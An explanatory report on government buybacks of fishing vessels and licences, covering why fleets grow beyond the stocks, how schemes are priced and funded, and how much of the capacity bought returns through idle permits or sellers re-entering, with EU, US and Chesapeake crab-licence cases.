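# Fishing fleet buybacks, the leakage of paid capacity cuts, and the comparison with AI compute

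## What a fishing buyback is and how leakage is counted

A fishing buyback, or decommissioning scheme, pays owners to scrap a fishing vessel, surrender a fishing licence, or both. Governments use buybacks when a fleet could catch far more fish than the stocks can replace. They aim to reduce fishing capacity, the amount of fish a fleet could catch in a period if its owners used it fully. The last formal assessment of the European Union's fleets, in 1995, estimated excess capacity at 40 per cent, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011).

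Leakage is the share of a paid capacity reduction that does not last or was never a real reduction. Some sellers were about to retire anyway, and some owners of unused licences start fishing once there are fewer boats to compete with. So when an agency pays for a buyback, it knows how much capacity it has bought, but not how much smaller the fleet will be some years later than it would have been without the payment.

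### Why fleets outgrow the fish

Under open access, anyone with a boat may fish. An owner deciding whether to start fishing weighs the boat's likely earnings against its costs, and has no reason to consider how much less the other boats will catch.

In an invented fishery, running a boat costs 100 a year (in thousands of dollars, including a normal living for the owner and crew). Each boat lands fish worth 300 less 2 for every boat in the fleet, because a bigger fleet thins out the stock. With 50 boats, each lands 200. The fleet lands 10,000 and spends 5,000, so it earns a surplus of 5,000, which economists call resource rent. A 51st boat would land 198 against costs of 100, so its owner joins. But the total catch rises by only 98, because the new boat takes the other 100 from the 50 boats already there. Boats keep joining until there are 100, each landing 100 and just covering its costs.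 The fleet still lands 10,000, the same as 50 boats did, but it no longer earns a surplus.

Real fishers also compete with equipment. Read and Buck's *Commercial Fishing* (1997), a briefing for the US Congress, described a spiral in which falling catch rates lead owners to buy better gear to keep up their short-term profits, which lowers catch rates further. Owners don't benefit from holding back, since a rival will probably take the fish they leave in the water. This competition to catch fish before others do is called the race to fish. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2001), testimony to Congress from the federal audit office, described owners spending on more gear, more days at sea, bigger crews, and larger replacement vessels. Policy has sometimes made the problem worse. The US fishery act of 1976 aimed in part to expand the American fleet and push out foreign boats, and by 1993, Read and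 Buck reported, employment on US fishing vessels had risen by 60 per cent and landings by 50 per cent.

Managers have a few ways to interrupt this, each acting on a different part of the problem. Limited entry caps the number of licences. It keeps newcomers out but doesn't restrict what licence holders do with their boats, and it works only if the cap is tight. In many US fisheries the cap came so late, or on such generous terms, that Read and Buck thought the result hardly different from open access. Owners also build boats that fall outside the rules. In 1985 Britain introduced licences for boats over 10 metres that fished the stocks most at risk. Owners responded with "rule beaters" just under 10 metres, and in 1992 the government froze licences for boats of every length.

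A total allowable catch (TAC) is a legal limit on a year's catch from a stock. If officials enforce it, it protects the fish whatever the size of the fleet. But it can make the race to fish worse, because everyone tries to catch fish before the season closes and the fastest boats get the most. An oversized fleet also creates pressure to raise the limit. The Court of Auditors blamed overcapacity for pressure on EU ministers to set limits above scientific advice, and in the north-east Atlantic limits exceeded the advice by 59 per cent in 2005 and 34 per cent in 2010.

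An individual transferable quota (ITQ) gives its holder a tradable right to a fixed share of the TAC. Someone who holds 1 per cent of a 10,000-tonne limit can catch 100 tonnes, whether in January or in June, and a faster boat doesn't increase that amount. An owner with high costs can sell the share to one with low costs and tie up the boat, so capacity can leave without any public payment. GAO's *Individual Fishing Quotas* credited such programmes in the United States with reducing excessive investment in boats, though it also recorded concerns about processors and fishing towns. The Court of Auditors reported that Denmark introduced transferable quotas for most of its fleet, and that its capacity fell by 27 per cent between 2003 and 2009, mostly without decommissioning aid. The Court cautioned that the mixed fisheries elsewhere in EU waters are a different case.

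A buyback changes none of these rules. In the invented fishery, if a government buys 20 of the 100 boats, each of the remaining 80 will in time land a catch worth 140 against costs of 100. The scheme was meant to produce that profit, but the profit also attracts anyone who can still enter the fishery. *Buybacks in Fisheries* (Squires, Joseph and Groves, 2006) makes the general point that, without limits on entry, the profits a successful buyback restores strengthen the incentive that built the surplus fleet.

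### What the money buys, and whose money it is

A scheme can buy the boat, the licence or both. If it buys only the boat, the owner may be able to transfer the licence to another, possibly better, boat. If it buys only the licence, the boat can still fish somewhere else. Squires and colleagues noted that buying licences is usually cheapest and buying both is most expensive, but a low price may mean that the licence is little used. Many holders keep an unused licence so that they can fish in a good year, and they will sell for the least. Where fishers hold quota, an agency can buy quota shares instead. Read and Buck pointed out that this reduces what the fleet can catch but removes no boats directly, so owners decide who stops fishing. Some schemes have bought only fishing gear.

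Most schemes set the price by reverse auction. Owners submit bids, and the agency accepts the cheapest until the money runs out. Because boats differ, the agency needs a common measure to compare bids. Britain's 1993 scheme used vessel capacity units, which are length times breadth in metres plus 0.45 times engine power in kilowatts. A boat 20 metres long and 6 metres wide with a 300-kilowatt engine came to 255 units. A pilot scheme in New England in the mid-1990s divided each bid by the boat's recent yearly earnings from the fish in question. The British measure favours boats with big hulls and engines offered at a low price, even if they catch little, whereas the New England measure favours boats that have been fishing.

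If the agency resells a boat to fishers elsewhere, the buyback may just move excess fishing capacity there. Current US law on disaster-funded buybacks requires that a purchased vessel never fish again anywhere in the world, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fishery Disaster Assistance* (2025). Owners may scrap the vessel, give it up for research or training, or use it for something else other than fishing.

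Taxpayers have paid most of the cost of buybacks. The alternative is to charge the fishers who stay, since they gain the catch of those who leave. American rules separate "subsidized" programmes, which involve no loan, from "financed" ones, in which the government lends at least part of the money and recovers it through a fee on landings. The eCFR's *Fishing Capacity Reduction Framework* (2024), the online text of the federal regulations, gives fishers a vote on the fee and limits the loan to what 5 per cent of the expected landed value would repay in 20 years. A fishery landing $50 million of fish a year could thus pay at most $2.5 million a year, which would repay a loan of about $31 million at 5 per cent interest.

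The Pacific groundfish buyback shows how long such a debt can last. It removed 91 vessels and 239 permits for $45.7 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was a loan that trawlers were still repaying in 2025 with 2.25 per cent of the value of their landings, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. The line between public and industry money is also less clear than those labels suggest, because in 2020 the agency cut the loan's principal by $5.9 million under an act of Congress.

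How a buyback is funded can affect leakage. Squires and colleagues observed that a public grant brings outside cash into the industry, which a seller may spend on another boat. Under a loan, the remaining fishers pay for every boat that leaves, so they have a motive to complain when one comes back. The public still carries much of the risk of default.

### Three records

The European Community, now the European Union, began its common fisheries policy in 1983 and until 2002 managed its fleets through multiannual guidance programmes, in which ministers set each country a target for cutting capacity. The ministers tended to weaken what the Commission proposed. For the third programme, the Commission proposed cuts of 30 per cent for fleets fishing for bottom-living species and 20 per cent for those fishing for flatfish, but ministers adopted 20 and 15. The European Commission (2000) estimated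 that these cuts came to about 10 per cent of the whole fleet. In the first three years of the fourth programme, which ran from 1997 to the end of 2002, the fleet shrank by about 4 per cent in tonnage and 5.6 per cent in engine power (European Parliament, *Agenda 2000*). The European Parliament's *Multiannual guidance programmes for the fishing fleets end 1999 MAGP*, which summarises the same Commission review, adds that the programmes did not seem directly responsible for most of the recent reduction. The EU fund that paid for decommissioning also paid for building and modernising vessels, as a minister told the British parliament in 1998 (UK Parliament, *Fishing Industry EU Assistance*). In 2002 the Commission concluded that the programmes had failed to halt the growth of effective capacity, and the Union dropped them but kept paying to scrap vessels. The European Fisheries Fund of 2007–13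 was worth €4.3 billion, of which €1.2 billion was for adapting fleets, including decommissioning. The interim target for fleets was to remove 140,000 gross tonnes, or 7 per cent of the total, by 2010. The Court of Auditors found that fleets had shed 138,427 gross tonnes by the end of 2009, and that the Union still had too much capacity.

Congress authorised ten federal buyback programmes in the United States between 1976 and October 1999, at a total cost of about $160 million. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (1999) divides that into about $80 million of federal grants, a $75 million loan and $5 million of state and private money. The early programmes helped salmon fishers in the Northwest, and about $140 million of the total came after 1995. More than half of the $160 million went on nine of the 30 factory trawlers in the Bering Sea pollock fishery, which were bought for $90.2 million. Another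 $24.4 million bought 79 boats that fished for cod, haddock and other groundfish off New England. The aims were mixed from the start: to cut capacity, to relieve fishers after a closure or natural disaster, to raise profits for those who stayed and to conserve fish. A scheme meant to relieve hardship will choose different boats from one meant to remove catching power, and GAO found in 2001 that the government had done little to check whether the recent programmes had achieved either aim. Several later schemes used loans. One spent $36 million to remove three vessels and 12 licences and permits from Alaska's longline fleet, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Longline Catcher Processor Subsector of the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands Non-Pollock*. Another financed a buyback of salmon boats in south-east Alaska with up to $23.5 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Southeast Alaska Purse Seine Salmon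 Fishery Buyback Program*. Grants remain available, and WeAreAquaculture's *NOAA allocates $123.6M in fishery disaster aid for fishing communities* reports that state-run buybacks were among the permitted uses of a round of disaster aid in 2026.

Australia relied on industry funding earlier than either. By the time Read and Buck wrote in 1997, fishers in its northern prawn and barramundi fisheries had paid for most of their own buybacks, with the federal government as guarantor. The prawn scheme was also one of the few compulsory buybacks anywhere. Each vessel needed a certain number of units to fish. Owners lost 30 per cent of their units and had to replace them by buying from other vessels if they wanted to keep fishing. If ten equal boats each need 100 units and each loses 30, 700 units remain, enough for seven boats, so three owners must sell up. The aim was to shrink the fleet at little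 public expense. A publicly funded national package of licence purchases followed in 2005–06.

### Counting what lasts

The same small sum applies to all of these schemes:

lasting reduction = capacity bought − capacity that would have left anyway − capacity that returns

Suppose a government buys 20 units from a fleet of 100 working units, and some further licences are unused. Four of the 20 belonged to owners who would have retired over the same period without the money, so the payment for them is deadweight. After the boats have gone, 5 idle units become active because there are more fish for each boat. The lasting reduction is 20 − 4 − 5, or 11 units. Leakage is the other 9, which is 45 per cent of what the government paid for. If it paid $1 million a unit, each unit of lasting reduction cost about $1.8 million.

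Comparing the fleet with and without the scheme gives the same answer. With the scheme, the working fleet is 80 plus 5, or 85. Without it, the fleet would have been 96, so the scheme reduced the fleet by 11. Comparing the fleet before and after the scheme gives a reduction of 15, from 100 to 85, and counting receipts gives 20. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures the scheme's effect.

The two deductions are harder to estimate than the example suggests. Nobody observes the fleet that would have existed without the scheme, so deadweight is always an estimate, and it depends on the time allowed. If an owner who meant to retire in six years sells today, the sale counts as a full cut when measured after two years and as no cut after ten. The starting figure may also be too high if owners who expected an offer kept or built boats to get the payment. The deduction for returning capacity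 should include only the units that the buyback drew back, because idle boats also return to fishing when prices rise or a stock recovers for other reasons.

Leakage estimates also depend on how capacity is measured, so an estimate that doesn't name its unit is hard to interpret. EU regulators record nominal capacity, using gross tonnage, which measures a vessel's enclosed volume, and engine power in kilowatts. Effective capacity is what the fleet can actually catch, which also depends on gear, electronics and skill. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) compares several measures used by the US fisheries agency: the actual catch, the number of permits with little or no catch, and an index of length, tonnage and horsepower. These measures can give very different results. In New England, previously idle boats that began fishing after the buyback had brought back about a tenth of the removed capacity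 by 1998, measured by their catch. Measured by their size and power, they could bring back more than two-thirds.

Boats that move to another fishery should be counted separately. Suppose that 3 of the 11 lasting units in the example leave for the lobster grounds. The reduction is still 11 for the fishery that the scheme was meant to protect, but only 8 for the country's fisheries together, and the lobster stock is worse off than before. Both figures are needed, because subtracting the 3 from the first would understate what the scheme did for its own fishery, and leaving them out altogether would hide the harm to the lobster fishery. US rules require anyone who asks for a loan-financed buyback to assess its likely effect on other fisheries. Where several countries share a stock, capacity can also return through other countries' fleets. Squires and colleagues reported that after Italy bought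 out its drift-net swordfish boats in the Mediterranean, other countries' fleets expanded to fill the gap. Although no Italian boat had come back, this expansion counts as return for the swordfish stock and belongs in the third term of the sum.

Capacity creep, the yearly rise in the catching power of boats whose recorded size does not change, does not fit the subtraction. It comes from better sonar, nets and navigation, it affects every boat that stays, and most of it would happen without a buyback. The European Commission has put it at around 3 per cent a year. At that rate the 85 units left in the example catch as much as the original 100 after five and a half years, and anyone who had set 85 as the safe size of the fleet has lost the whole gain. But the 96 units that would have existed without the scheme would by then catch as much as 113, so the scheme still accounts for a difference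 of about 13, slightly more than at the start. Creep can therefore defeat the purpose of a buyback without being leakage from it. The exception is the creep that the buyback itself causes, when sellers or remaining owners spend the buyback money and the new profits on better equipment. In principle that part counts as returning capacity, but it is very hard to separate because it takes the form of the same sonar sets and nets as the rest.

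## Paying for boats that would have stopped anyway

The first deduction in that sum, capacity that would have left anyway, arises because owners know more about their boats than the agency does. An owner knows whether the engine will last another season, what the boat costs to run, and whether anyone in the family wants to take it over, while the agency has a register of lengths, tonnages and engine ratings. The usual result is adverse selection, in which a price that suits the average boat mostly attracts the poor ones. In several buybacks the boats on offer were older, in worse repair and less productive than the rest, according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a comparison of schemes in many countries. Many of the owners were close to retirement, and the payment brought it forward. Because the agency added to the demand for boats, these sellers also got a better price than they otherwise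 would have.

A simple model of bidding shows why agencies buy boats that would soon have stopped fishing, even when nobody cheats. An owner should accept any price that covers the boat's future profits, discounted to today, plus the cost of scrapping it minus its scrap value. Suppose two boats each earn a profit of $20,000 a year and would each cost $10,000 net to scrap. One is worn out and has a single season left, while the other can fish for ten more years. At 5 per cent interest, the first owner should accept about $29,000 and the second about $164,000. An agency that buys the cheapest boats chooses the first and pays about $29,000 to prevent one year of fishing. The second would have cost about $16,000 for each year of fishing prevented.

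If the agency expects only poor boats and sets a low price to match, owners of good boats won't sell, and the agency will get only poor boats. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* suggests raising the offer or letting owners name their own price.

Public money can also replace a buyback that the industry would have paid for itself. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports anecdotal evidence that Norwegian boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance their own buyback and dropped it when they learned that the government was willing to pay. If that is right, Norway paid to remove some capacity that would have gone anyway, even though the boats could have kept fishing for years.

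When a boat would have stopped fishing anyway, paying its owner to stop only moves money from taxpayers to the owner. A buyback makes the economy as a whole better off only if it saves the fuel, labour and repairs that surplus boats would have used, and a boat on its way out was about to stop using them. *Buyback Programs in Commercial Fisheries*, by Weninger and McConnell, separates the gain from the transfer by modelling a fishery with a total allowable catch, in which each owner decides how much to invest based on what the others invest. The net gain depends on whether and how fast the remaining boats can replace the catching power the agency bought, and on how much of their past investment in boats owners can recover. It is likely to be positive only under exceptional conditions. Weninger and McConnell's doubts are about replacement, and paying for boats that would have stopped anyway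 would make a buyback even more of a transfer.

### Ways of setting the price

The simplest method is a fixed offer, which owners take or leave. Most of the European governments that the European Court of Auditors examined in 2010 paid a fixed sum plus an amount that rose with the boat's gross tonnage. The owner of a 100-tonne boat received €457,000 in France, €527,000 in Spain and €553,000 in Denmark, whatever the boat caught. Such a scale is easy to publish and administer, but if it is too low, few owners apply, and if it is too high, the budget buys out fewer boats. The scales also ignored fishing rights, which owners in some countries could sell separately after collecting the aid. France's early payments generally exceeded second-hand boat prices, most noticeably in 1991, which gave owners who were thinking of selling a reason to scrap instead. The government later brought the payments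 into line with the market.

In a reverse auction the owners name the price, so the agency doesn't have to guess what each boat is worth to its owner. Many agencies still guard against absurd bids by setting a reserve price, the most they will pay for a particular boat or licence. When Texas bought shrimp licences, it calculated a value for each one, rejected any bid above that value, and started with the licences whose bids were furthest below it. A licence valued at $9,000 and offered for $5,000 would be bought before one valued at $6,000 and offered for $4,000. Other agencies have relied on independent appraisers or rules of thumb. In New England, NOAA Fisheries, the US agency in charge, found that it could buy out a boat for about one year of its gross revenue.

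Running the auction in several rounds, as Texas did, lets the agency learn what owners will accept and adjust its criteria. It also gives owners a reason to hold out, since the remaining licences gain value as the agency retires others.

The unit an agency uses to compare bids largely determines which boats leave. Suppose two 100-ton boats bid in an auction that ranks offers by price per ton of boat. One works all year. The other is tied up for most of it, so its owner would sell for little more than the value of the hull and would probably underbid the first.

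| | Working boat | Idle boat |
|---|---|---|
| Size of boat | 100 tons | 100 tons |
| Yearly catch | 200 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Owner's bid | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| Bid per ton of boat | $5,000 | $600 |
| Bid per tonne of yearly catch | $2,500 | $12,000 |

The idle boat wins easily. The agency could buy ten boats like it for $600,000 and remove 1,000 tons from the register, but together they catch only 50 tonnes of fish a year. The working boat costs $500,000 and catches 200 tonnes, so it would win if the agency ranked the same bids by price per tonne of catch. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* concludes more generally that when an auction pays for size, less active owners can be expected to win, because they give up less income for the same payment. Ranking by past earnings, as New England did, avoids this only if the agency has reliable records for each boat.

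Graff Zivin and Mullins (2015), in *Vessel buybacks in fisheries*, modelled buybacks that fishers finance themselves. They compared a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with purchases in sequence, and an equal charge for every remaining boat with charges based on how much each one gains. In their model, the amount of capacity removed varied greatly with the structure of the scheme and with what the buyer knew about individual vessels.

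### What the European auditors found

The Court of Auditors visited Denmark, Spain, France, Italy, Poland, Portugal and the United Kingdom between May and November 2010 to check how these problems worked out in practice. It chose these seven member states for the size of their fleets and the money available to them. It examined 126 projects that had received €33.4 million from the European Fisheries Fund since 2008 for scrapping or modernising boats.

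To qualify for aid in France, a boat had to hold a valid navigation licence when the authorities made their decision. But in June 2008 they accepted an application from the owner of a boat whose licence had expired in July 2006. The boat had not fished in 2007 and could not get a new licence without a major refit. The owner received €1,284,534, of which the EU fund paid €513,813.

Spain required proof that a boat had fished for at least 90 days in each of the two years before the application, or at least 120 days in the last year. A severe fire in South America put one boat out of action in September 2007, nine months before its owner applied, but it still met the condition. The owner received €1,611,641 and had the boat scrapped in Uruguay. The owner of another boat, idle since May 2007, applied in July 2008 with proof of more than 120 days' fishing in 2006 but none for 2007. The authorities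 paid €780,794 anyway.

In England a boat had to be licensed and seaworthy to qualify. One owner moved his boat's licence to another of his vessels in July 2008. When he applied the following January, the authorities advised him to license the boat again. He did so for nine days, then surrendered the licence and collected £14,000. Another owner received £171,865 for a boat that had been unseaworthy for months because it needed a new engine. These five owners together received about €3.9 million.

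Other payments went to boats that fished hard but caught little cod. The main French cod scheme required a permit to fish for cod but no record of cod catches. One boat scrapped under the scheme had landed 563 tonnes of fish in 2007 and 2008, of which 1.4 per cent was cod. A separate scheme for the Celtic Sea was open to boats that earned at least 25 per cent of their revenue from cod, whiting, monkfish and megrim combined, so an owner could qualify without catching any cod. Cod made up 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of the catch of three boats that the auditors checked. Scrapping these boats removed working capacity and may have helped other stocks, but it did almost nothing for cod. In Poland, nearly every boat in the Baltic fleet could apply to a scheme meant for the cod fleet.

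France also claimed credit for exits it had already arranged. In 2008 the EU offered more generous aid to fleets suffering from high fuel prices. France reported that two schemes under these rules had cut the capacity of a group of 36 boats by a third, or 1,480 tonnes. But France had already accepted ten of the 18 scrapped boats into earlier schemes, and those ten accounted for 1,213 of the tonnes. The Court found that the new schemes had really cut the group's capacity by 267 tonnes, or 6 per cent.

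These cases are a selection, and the Court of Auditors gave no overall rate of deadweight. The five idle boats came from 30 projects, ten each in France, Spain and England, too few to show how common such payments were across the fund. Some of the five might have fished again, since an owner can repair fire damage or replace an engine. On the other hand, auditors can tell from licences and fishing records that a boat has stopped, but not that the owner of an active boat planned to retire the following spring. Payments to owners who were about to retire may well account for more deadweight than payments for idle boats.

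The European Commission, in its reply to the Court of Auditors, accepted the risk of paying for boats that would have stopped anyway, but argued that the aid still prevents owners from replacing them. Under EU rules, a new boat can join a national fleet only if equal tonnage and engine power leaves it. An owner who retires a boat without aid can use its capacity to bring in another, but an owner who scraps it with aid cannot. This argument is fair where governments enforce the rule strictly, as the Commission said most do. It is weaker as a defence of the whole system, because the national ceilings were so loose by the end of 2009 that EU fleets could have grown by almost 200,000 tonnes without breaking them. It also hardly applies to the English boat with the nine-day licence, because its owner was already using the boat's original licence on another vessel.

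### Tests of activity and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to refuse boats that haven't been fishing. EU rules set a minimum number of fishing days over the two years before an application, and Denmark and France applied such a test. The test failed in the Spanish cases. The burned boat passed because the test covered past fishing days but not whether the boat could still fish, and the other passed because officials accepted evidence for the wrong year. Checking that a boat is working on the day of the application would catch both, but it would also encourage owners to revive a boat just long enough to qualify, as the English owner did. A long test period that ends before the agency announces the scheme is harder to game.

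The New England buyback had rules on what a vessel fished for as well as how much it fished. To sell a vessel, an owner had to show that at least 65 per cent of its fishing revenue had come from groundfish in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994. Under such a strict rule, the French boats that caught almost no cod could have qualified only if the rest of their catch counted as target species. The New England rule also covered a group of species, so it excluded boats that fished mainly for other things but did not guarantee that each qualifying boat caught much cod.

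Strict eligibility tests raise the price of each boat, because an owner with a good business asks more to give it up. The 79 boats bought in New England cost about $309,000 each. Strict tests also exclude boats that fish for the target stock part of the time, and these boats can switch to it full-time once competitors have left. Idle licences stay in the fishery too, and their holders can start using them again.

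A deeper problem is that past catches may be a poor guide to future ones. The Commission used this argument to defend the Polish scheme. From 2009 to 2011, Poland allotted its cod quota by lottery. About two-thirds of its Baltic fleet stopped fishing for cod each year, and basically any boat could draw a permit the next time. A test based on last year's cod catch would mostly pick out last year's lottery winners. A catch record is therefore a poor measure of what a Polish boat would have done without the scheme, though this doesn't by itself justify giving cod money to a boat suited to herring.

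Agencies can also ask owners to have a certified marine surveyor inspect the boat. An owner who agrees gives the agency some reason to think the boat is sound, and the agency can treat boats whose owners refuse as the worst of their type. This helps to weed out wrecks, but a surveyor can't tell whether the owner is about to retire.

### Crab licences in Maryland and Virginia

In 2009 Maryland and Virginia both held reverse auctions for licences to catch blue crabs in Chesapeake Bay. Maryland's auction complicates the advice to avoid buying idle capacity, because the state deliberately sought out unused licences. *To Bid or Not to Bid* (DePiper 2012), a doctoral study of the auctions, reports that between a third and a half of the two states' crab-pot licences went unused in any given year. Crab numbers were recovering, and officials feared that people with unused licences would start fishing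 again. In July 2009 Maryland wrote to holders that it had identified their licence as inactive and planned new rules that would affect it if they kept it (the letter appears in *Auction Design, Incentives, and Buying Back Maryland and Virginia Crab Licenses*).

Maryland had $3 million of federal disaster money and hoped to buy 2,000 of its smallest commercial crabbing licences, which allow 50 pots each. Only 494 holders bid in the auction. The median bid was about $4,900, according to Chesapeake Quarterly's *The Value Of Crabbing*, and FiskerForum reported that one holder asked for $425 million. The state rejected every bid and offered a fixed price of roughly $2,300. At that price 683 holders sold, and about half the money remained unspent.

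To learn why some people who would have taken $2,300 never entered the auction, DePiper matched the actual bids with a survey asking licence holders the lowest price they would accept. Those who valued their licences least and crabbed least tended not to bid. He thought the most likely reason was the effort of working out what a licence was worth, which is hardly worthwhile for someone who barely uses it. In his simulations, the states bought only 47 to 64 per cent of the licences that the same money could have bought if those holders had taken part. The estimate rests partly on what people said they would accept, which can differ from what they would do. Still, it shows that an auction can go wrong because the sellers lack information, not only because the buyer does.

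Of the 683 licences Maryland bought, 435 were inactive, so nearly two-thirds of the purchases took no crab pots out of the water at the time. That money was deadweight if the holders would never have gone crabbing. Rachel Dean, a commercial crabber who refused to sell a spare licence because she wanted to pass it to her daughters, told Chesapeake Quarterly that the state had only "got rid of the people who were never going to use the license". The survey partly supports her. Many who refused wanted a fallback in case they lost their jobs, or expected their licence to gain value, and people with such plans are more likely than those who sold to use a licence or sell it to someone who will. But DePiper also found that holders' expected use of their licences could differ a good deal from their past use, so some of the inactive licences would probably have come back into use. Maryland's officials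 also saw a benefit in having fewer possible crabbers to allow for when they set harvest limits.

The Virginia Marine Resources Commission (2009) received 664 bids and bought 359 crabbing licences, which allowed 75,441 crab pots, almost 20 per cent of those permitted in the state's waters. But only about 75 of the bids came from full-time crabbers, The Washington Times (2009) reported, and more than half came from people who crabbed part-time or were on a waiting list. The number of pots actually in the water therefore almost certainly fell by less than 20 per cent.

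## Unused permits, returning owners and moves to other fisheries

Most of the crabbing licences that Maryland bought were idle. In the New England groundfish buyback of 1995–98, by contrast, NOAA Fisheries bought working boats and left hundreds of unused permits with their holders. Regulators use the term latent capacity for vessels or licences that could legally be used for fishing but are used little or not at all. Capacity that an agency has paid to remove can return if holders start using latent permits. It can also return if sellers spend the money on another boat, or it can move to a fishery that the scheme was not meant to affect.

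### Why people keep licences they don't use

An unused licence gives its holder the option to start fishing at any time, and the holder loses little by waiting. In New England, a holder could keep a permit without catching any fish.

Suppose a licence costs $100 a year in fees, and in one year out of five its holder could earn $5,000 more by fishing than by working ashore. The licence brings in an average of $900 a year after fees, so at 5 per cent interest it is worth about $18,000. If an agency then buys out some of the competition, the holder might be able to earn the extra $5,000 in two years out of five. The licence would then bring in $1,900 a year after fees and be worth $38,000. In this example, the buyback more than doubles the value of the licence and doubles the number of years in which its holder will use it.

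Defra's *Summary of responses* (2022), which covers evidence that Britain's fisheries ministry collected about scallop and shellfish boats over 10 metres, gives other reasons for keeping unused licences. Owners offer them as security for bank loans and can add their capacity to an active licence. Holding several licences also lets a boat switch species with the season and the market. Of the 17 responses summarised, 41 per cent supported a cap on unused licences, but nobody offered evidence of how likely those licences were to come back into use.

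That likelihood depends on how much fishing must improve before the holders find it worthwhile. In the invented fishery, 100 boats just break even, each costing $100,000 a year to run. Suppose the government has capped licences at 130. The other 30 holders stay ashore because fishing would cost them more: $101,000 a year for the first, $102,000 for the second, and so on up to $130,000.

As before, the government buys 20 of the working boats, which raises each remaining boat's catch to 140. Idle permit holders then begin to fish, starting with those whose costs are lowest, and each new boat lowers every boat's catch by 2. The thirteenth to start spends 113 and lands 114. The fourteenth would spend 114 to land 112, so it doesn't start. The fleet settles at 93 boats instead of 80, which means 65 per cent of the capacity the government bought has returned.

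Buying idle licences as well would keep out fewer boats than the number of licences bought. If the government had also bought the 13 licences that came back into use, nine other holders would have started fishing, because a catch of 140 would have been enough to make it worthwhile for them too. The 13 purchases would therefore have kept only four boats off the water. To keep out every boat, the government would have had to buy all 30 licences. If every idle holder needed a catch of at least 145 to make fishing worthwhile, no boat would return, and buying idle licences would not reduce the number of boats fishing.

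### New England: 79 boats bought, 62 boats revived

NOAA Fisheries bought the 79 New England boats in two phases between June 1995 and May 1998. It took all their federal fishing permits, including those for groundfish. GAO told Congress in 2001 that the agency also required the vessels to be scrapped, sunk or moved to work other than fishing. The boats had clearly been active, catching about 15 million pounds of groundfish in the 1996 fishing year, 19 per cent of the fishery's total.

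But the 79 boats held fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,763 commercial groundfish permits. GAO set out how much each permit holder landed in the years that followed:

| Groundfish landed on the permit in the year | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 pounds | 871 | 894 | 865 | 849 |
| 1 to 1,000 pounds | 201 | 180 | 155 | 166 |
| None | 691 | 702 | 629 | 630 |
| All permits | 1,763 | 1,776 | 1,649 | 1,645 |

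In 1996, half of the permits yielded little or no fish. In 1999 there were still 796 such permits, ten times as many as the buyback had removed. NOAA Fisheries limited entry by issuing no new permits, but holders of existing permits could still go fishing. After 1996, 62 previously inactive boats began to catch groundfish.

In the 1998 fishing year these boats caught about 1.5 million pounds, only 10 per cent of what the 79 purchased boats had caught, although by size and power they had over two-thirds of the purchased capacity. Their catch was low because they fished so little. On average a revived boat was about 85 per cent as big and powerful as a purchased one, but it landed some 24,000 pounds a year against 190,000. Owners who have just come back may fish part-time or only in good weeks, and in those years regulators were also closing grounds and cutting the days that groundfish boats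 could spend at sea. GAO expected the revived boats to catch more as the stocks recovered. The 10 per cent therefore measures what had returned by 1998, which is the more useful figure for a manager worried about next year's catch. The two-thirds measures what could return if the owners fished as hard as the sellers had, so it is more useful for deciding whether the fleet will still be too big when the cod recover.

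Some of the 62 would probably have started fishing without the buyback, since boats enter and leave every fishery as prices and family circumstances change. GAO did not estimate how many, so not all of the 10 per cent can be counted as leakage. The number of permits with more than 1,000 pounds of catch fell by only 22 between 1996 and 1999, although 79 working boats had left, which suggests that other boats quickly replaced many of them. Some of that replacement may also have been ordinary turnover.

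The Department of Commerce, which oversees NOAA Fisheries, agreed that revived permits could wipe out the benefits of the buyback. It told GAO it had tried and failed to get the New England Fishery Management Council, the regional body that drafts the fishery's rules, to deal with them. GAO replied that the agency approves the council's plans and could press harder. Fishers were still catching cod too fast on Georges Bank and in the Gulf of Maine, and the council was considering a further cut in fishing days, which would fall on the boats that had stayed. In May 2001 NOAA Fisheries began public meetings on a second buyback, which would spend $10 million on groundfish permits alone. GAO noted that this time the proposal included a provision to discourage holders from reviving inactive permits.

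### Sellers who went on fishing

The New England scheme also left sellers free to keep fishing for groundfish, and many did. Between January and March 2000, GAO held telephone interviews with 54 of the 73 people whom NOAA Fisheries listed as sellers. The 54 had sold 60 of the 79 boats. Twenty-six were still active in the groundfish fishery, and for 22 it was their main occupation, as owners, captains or crew. Nine were mainly lobster fishers, 13 worked outside fishing, six had retired and three were unemployed.

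Only two of the 54 said they had sold because they had decided to retire. Forty blamed tighter regulation, such as shorter fishing time and closed grounds, and 13 said the scheme let them get rid of an old boat or get a price the open market would not pay. So the New England scheme probably paid for few retirements that were about to happen anyway, which fits its requirement of several years of groundfish earnings. But because the scheme selected for active fishers, many of them wanted to keep fishing.

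The sellers' spending supports the worry that a public grant gives the industry cash for new boats. Twelve sellers spent some of the money on another commercial fishing boat. Nine of those boats worked mainly in groundfish and three in lobster. Seven sellers bought gear to upgrade a boat they already owned. Most of the money seems to have gone elsewhere, because 24 sellers used it to pay taxes on the sale and 23 to pay debts on the boat they had sold.

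Of those who stayed in groundfish, 17 said they fished less than before the buyback, four said about the same and four said they fished more. The sellers had acquired 18 boats since the buyback, including those bought with other money. Ten were smaller than the boat sold and four were larger. When an owner replaces a big trawler with a smaller one, the scheme has still reduced the fleet's capacity, though by less than the agency paid for.

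By 1998, eight of the nine groundfish boats that sellers had bought with buyback money were landing groundfish. According to catch records, the eight landed 0.8 million pounds in 1996 under their previous owners and 1.5 million in 1998 under the sellers. Because these boats were already in the fishery, GAO counted only the increase, which was about 5 per cent of the catch that the agency had bought. Adding the 10 per cent from revived boats brings the loss by 1998 to about 15 per cent. The two-thirds figure covers only the 62 revived boats, not the returning sellers.

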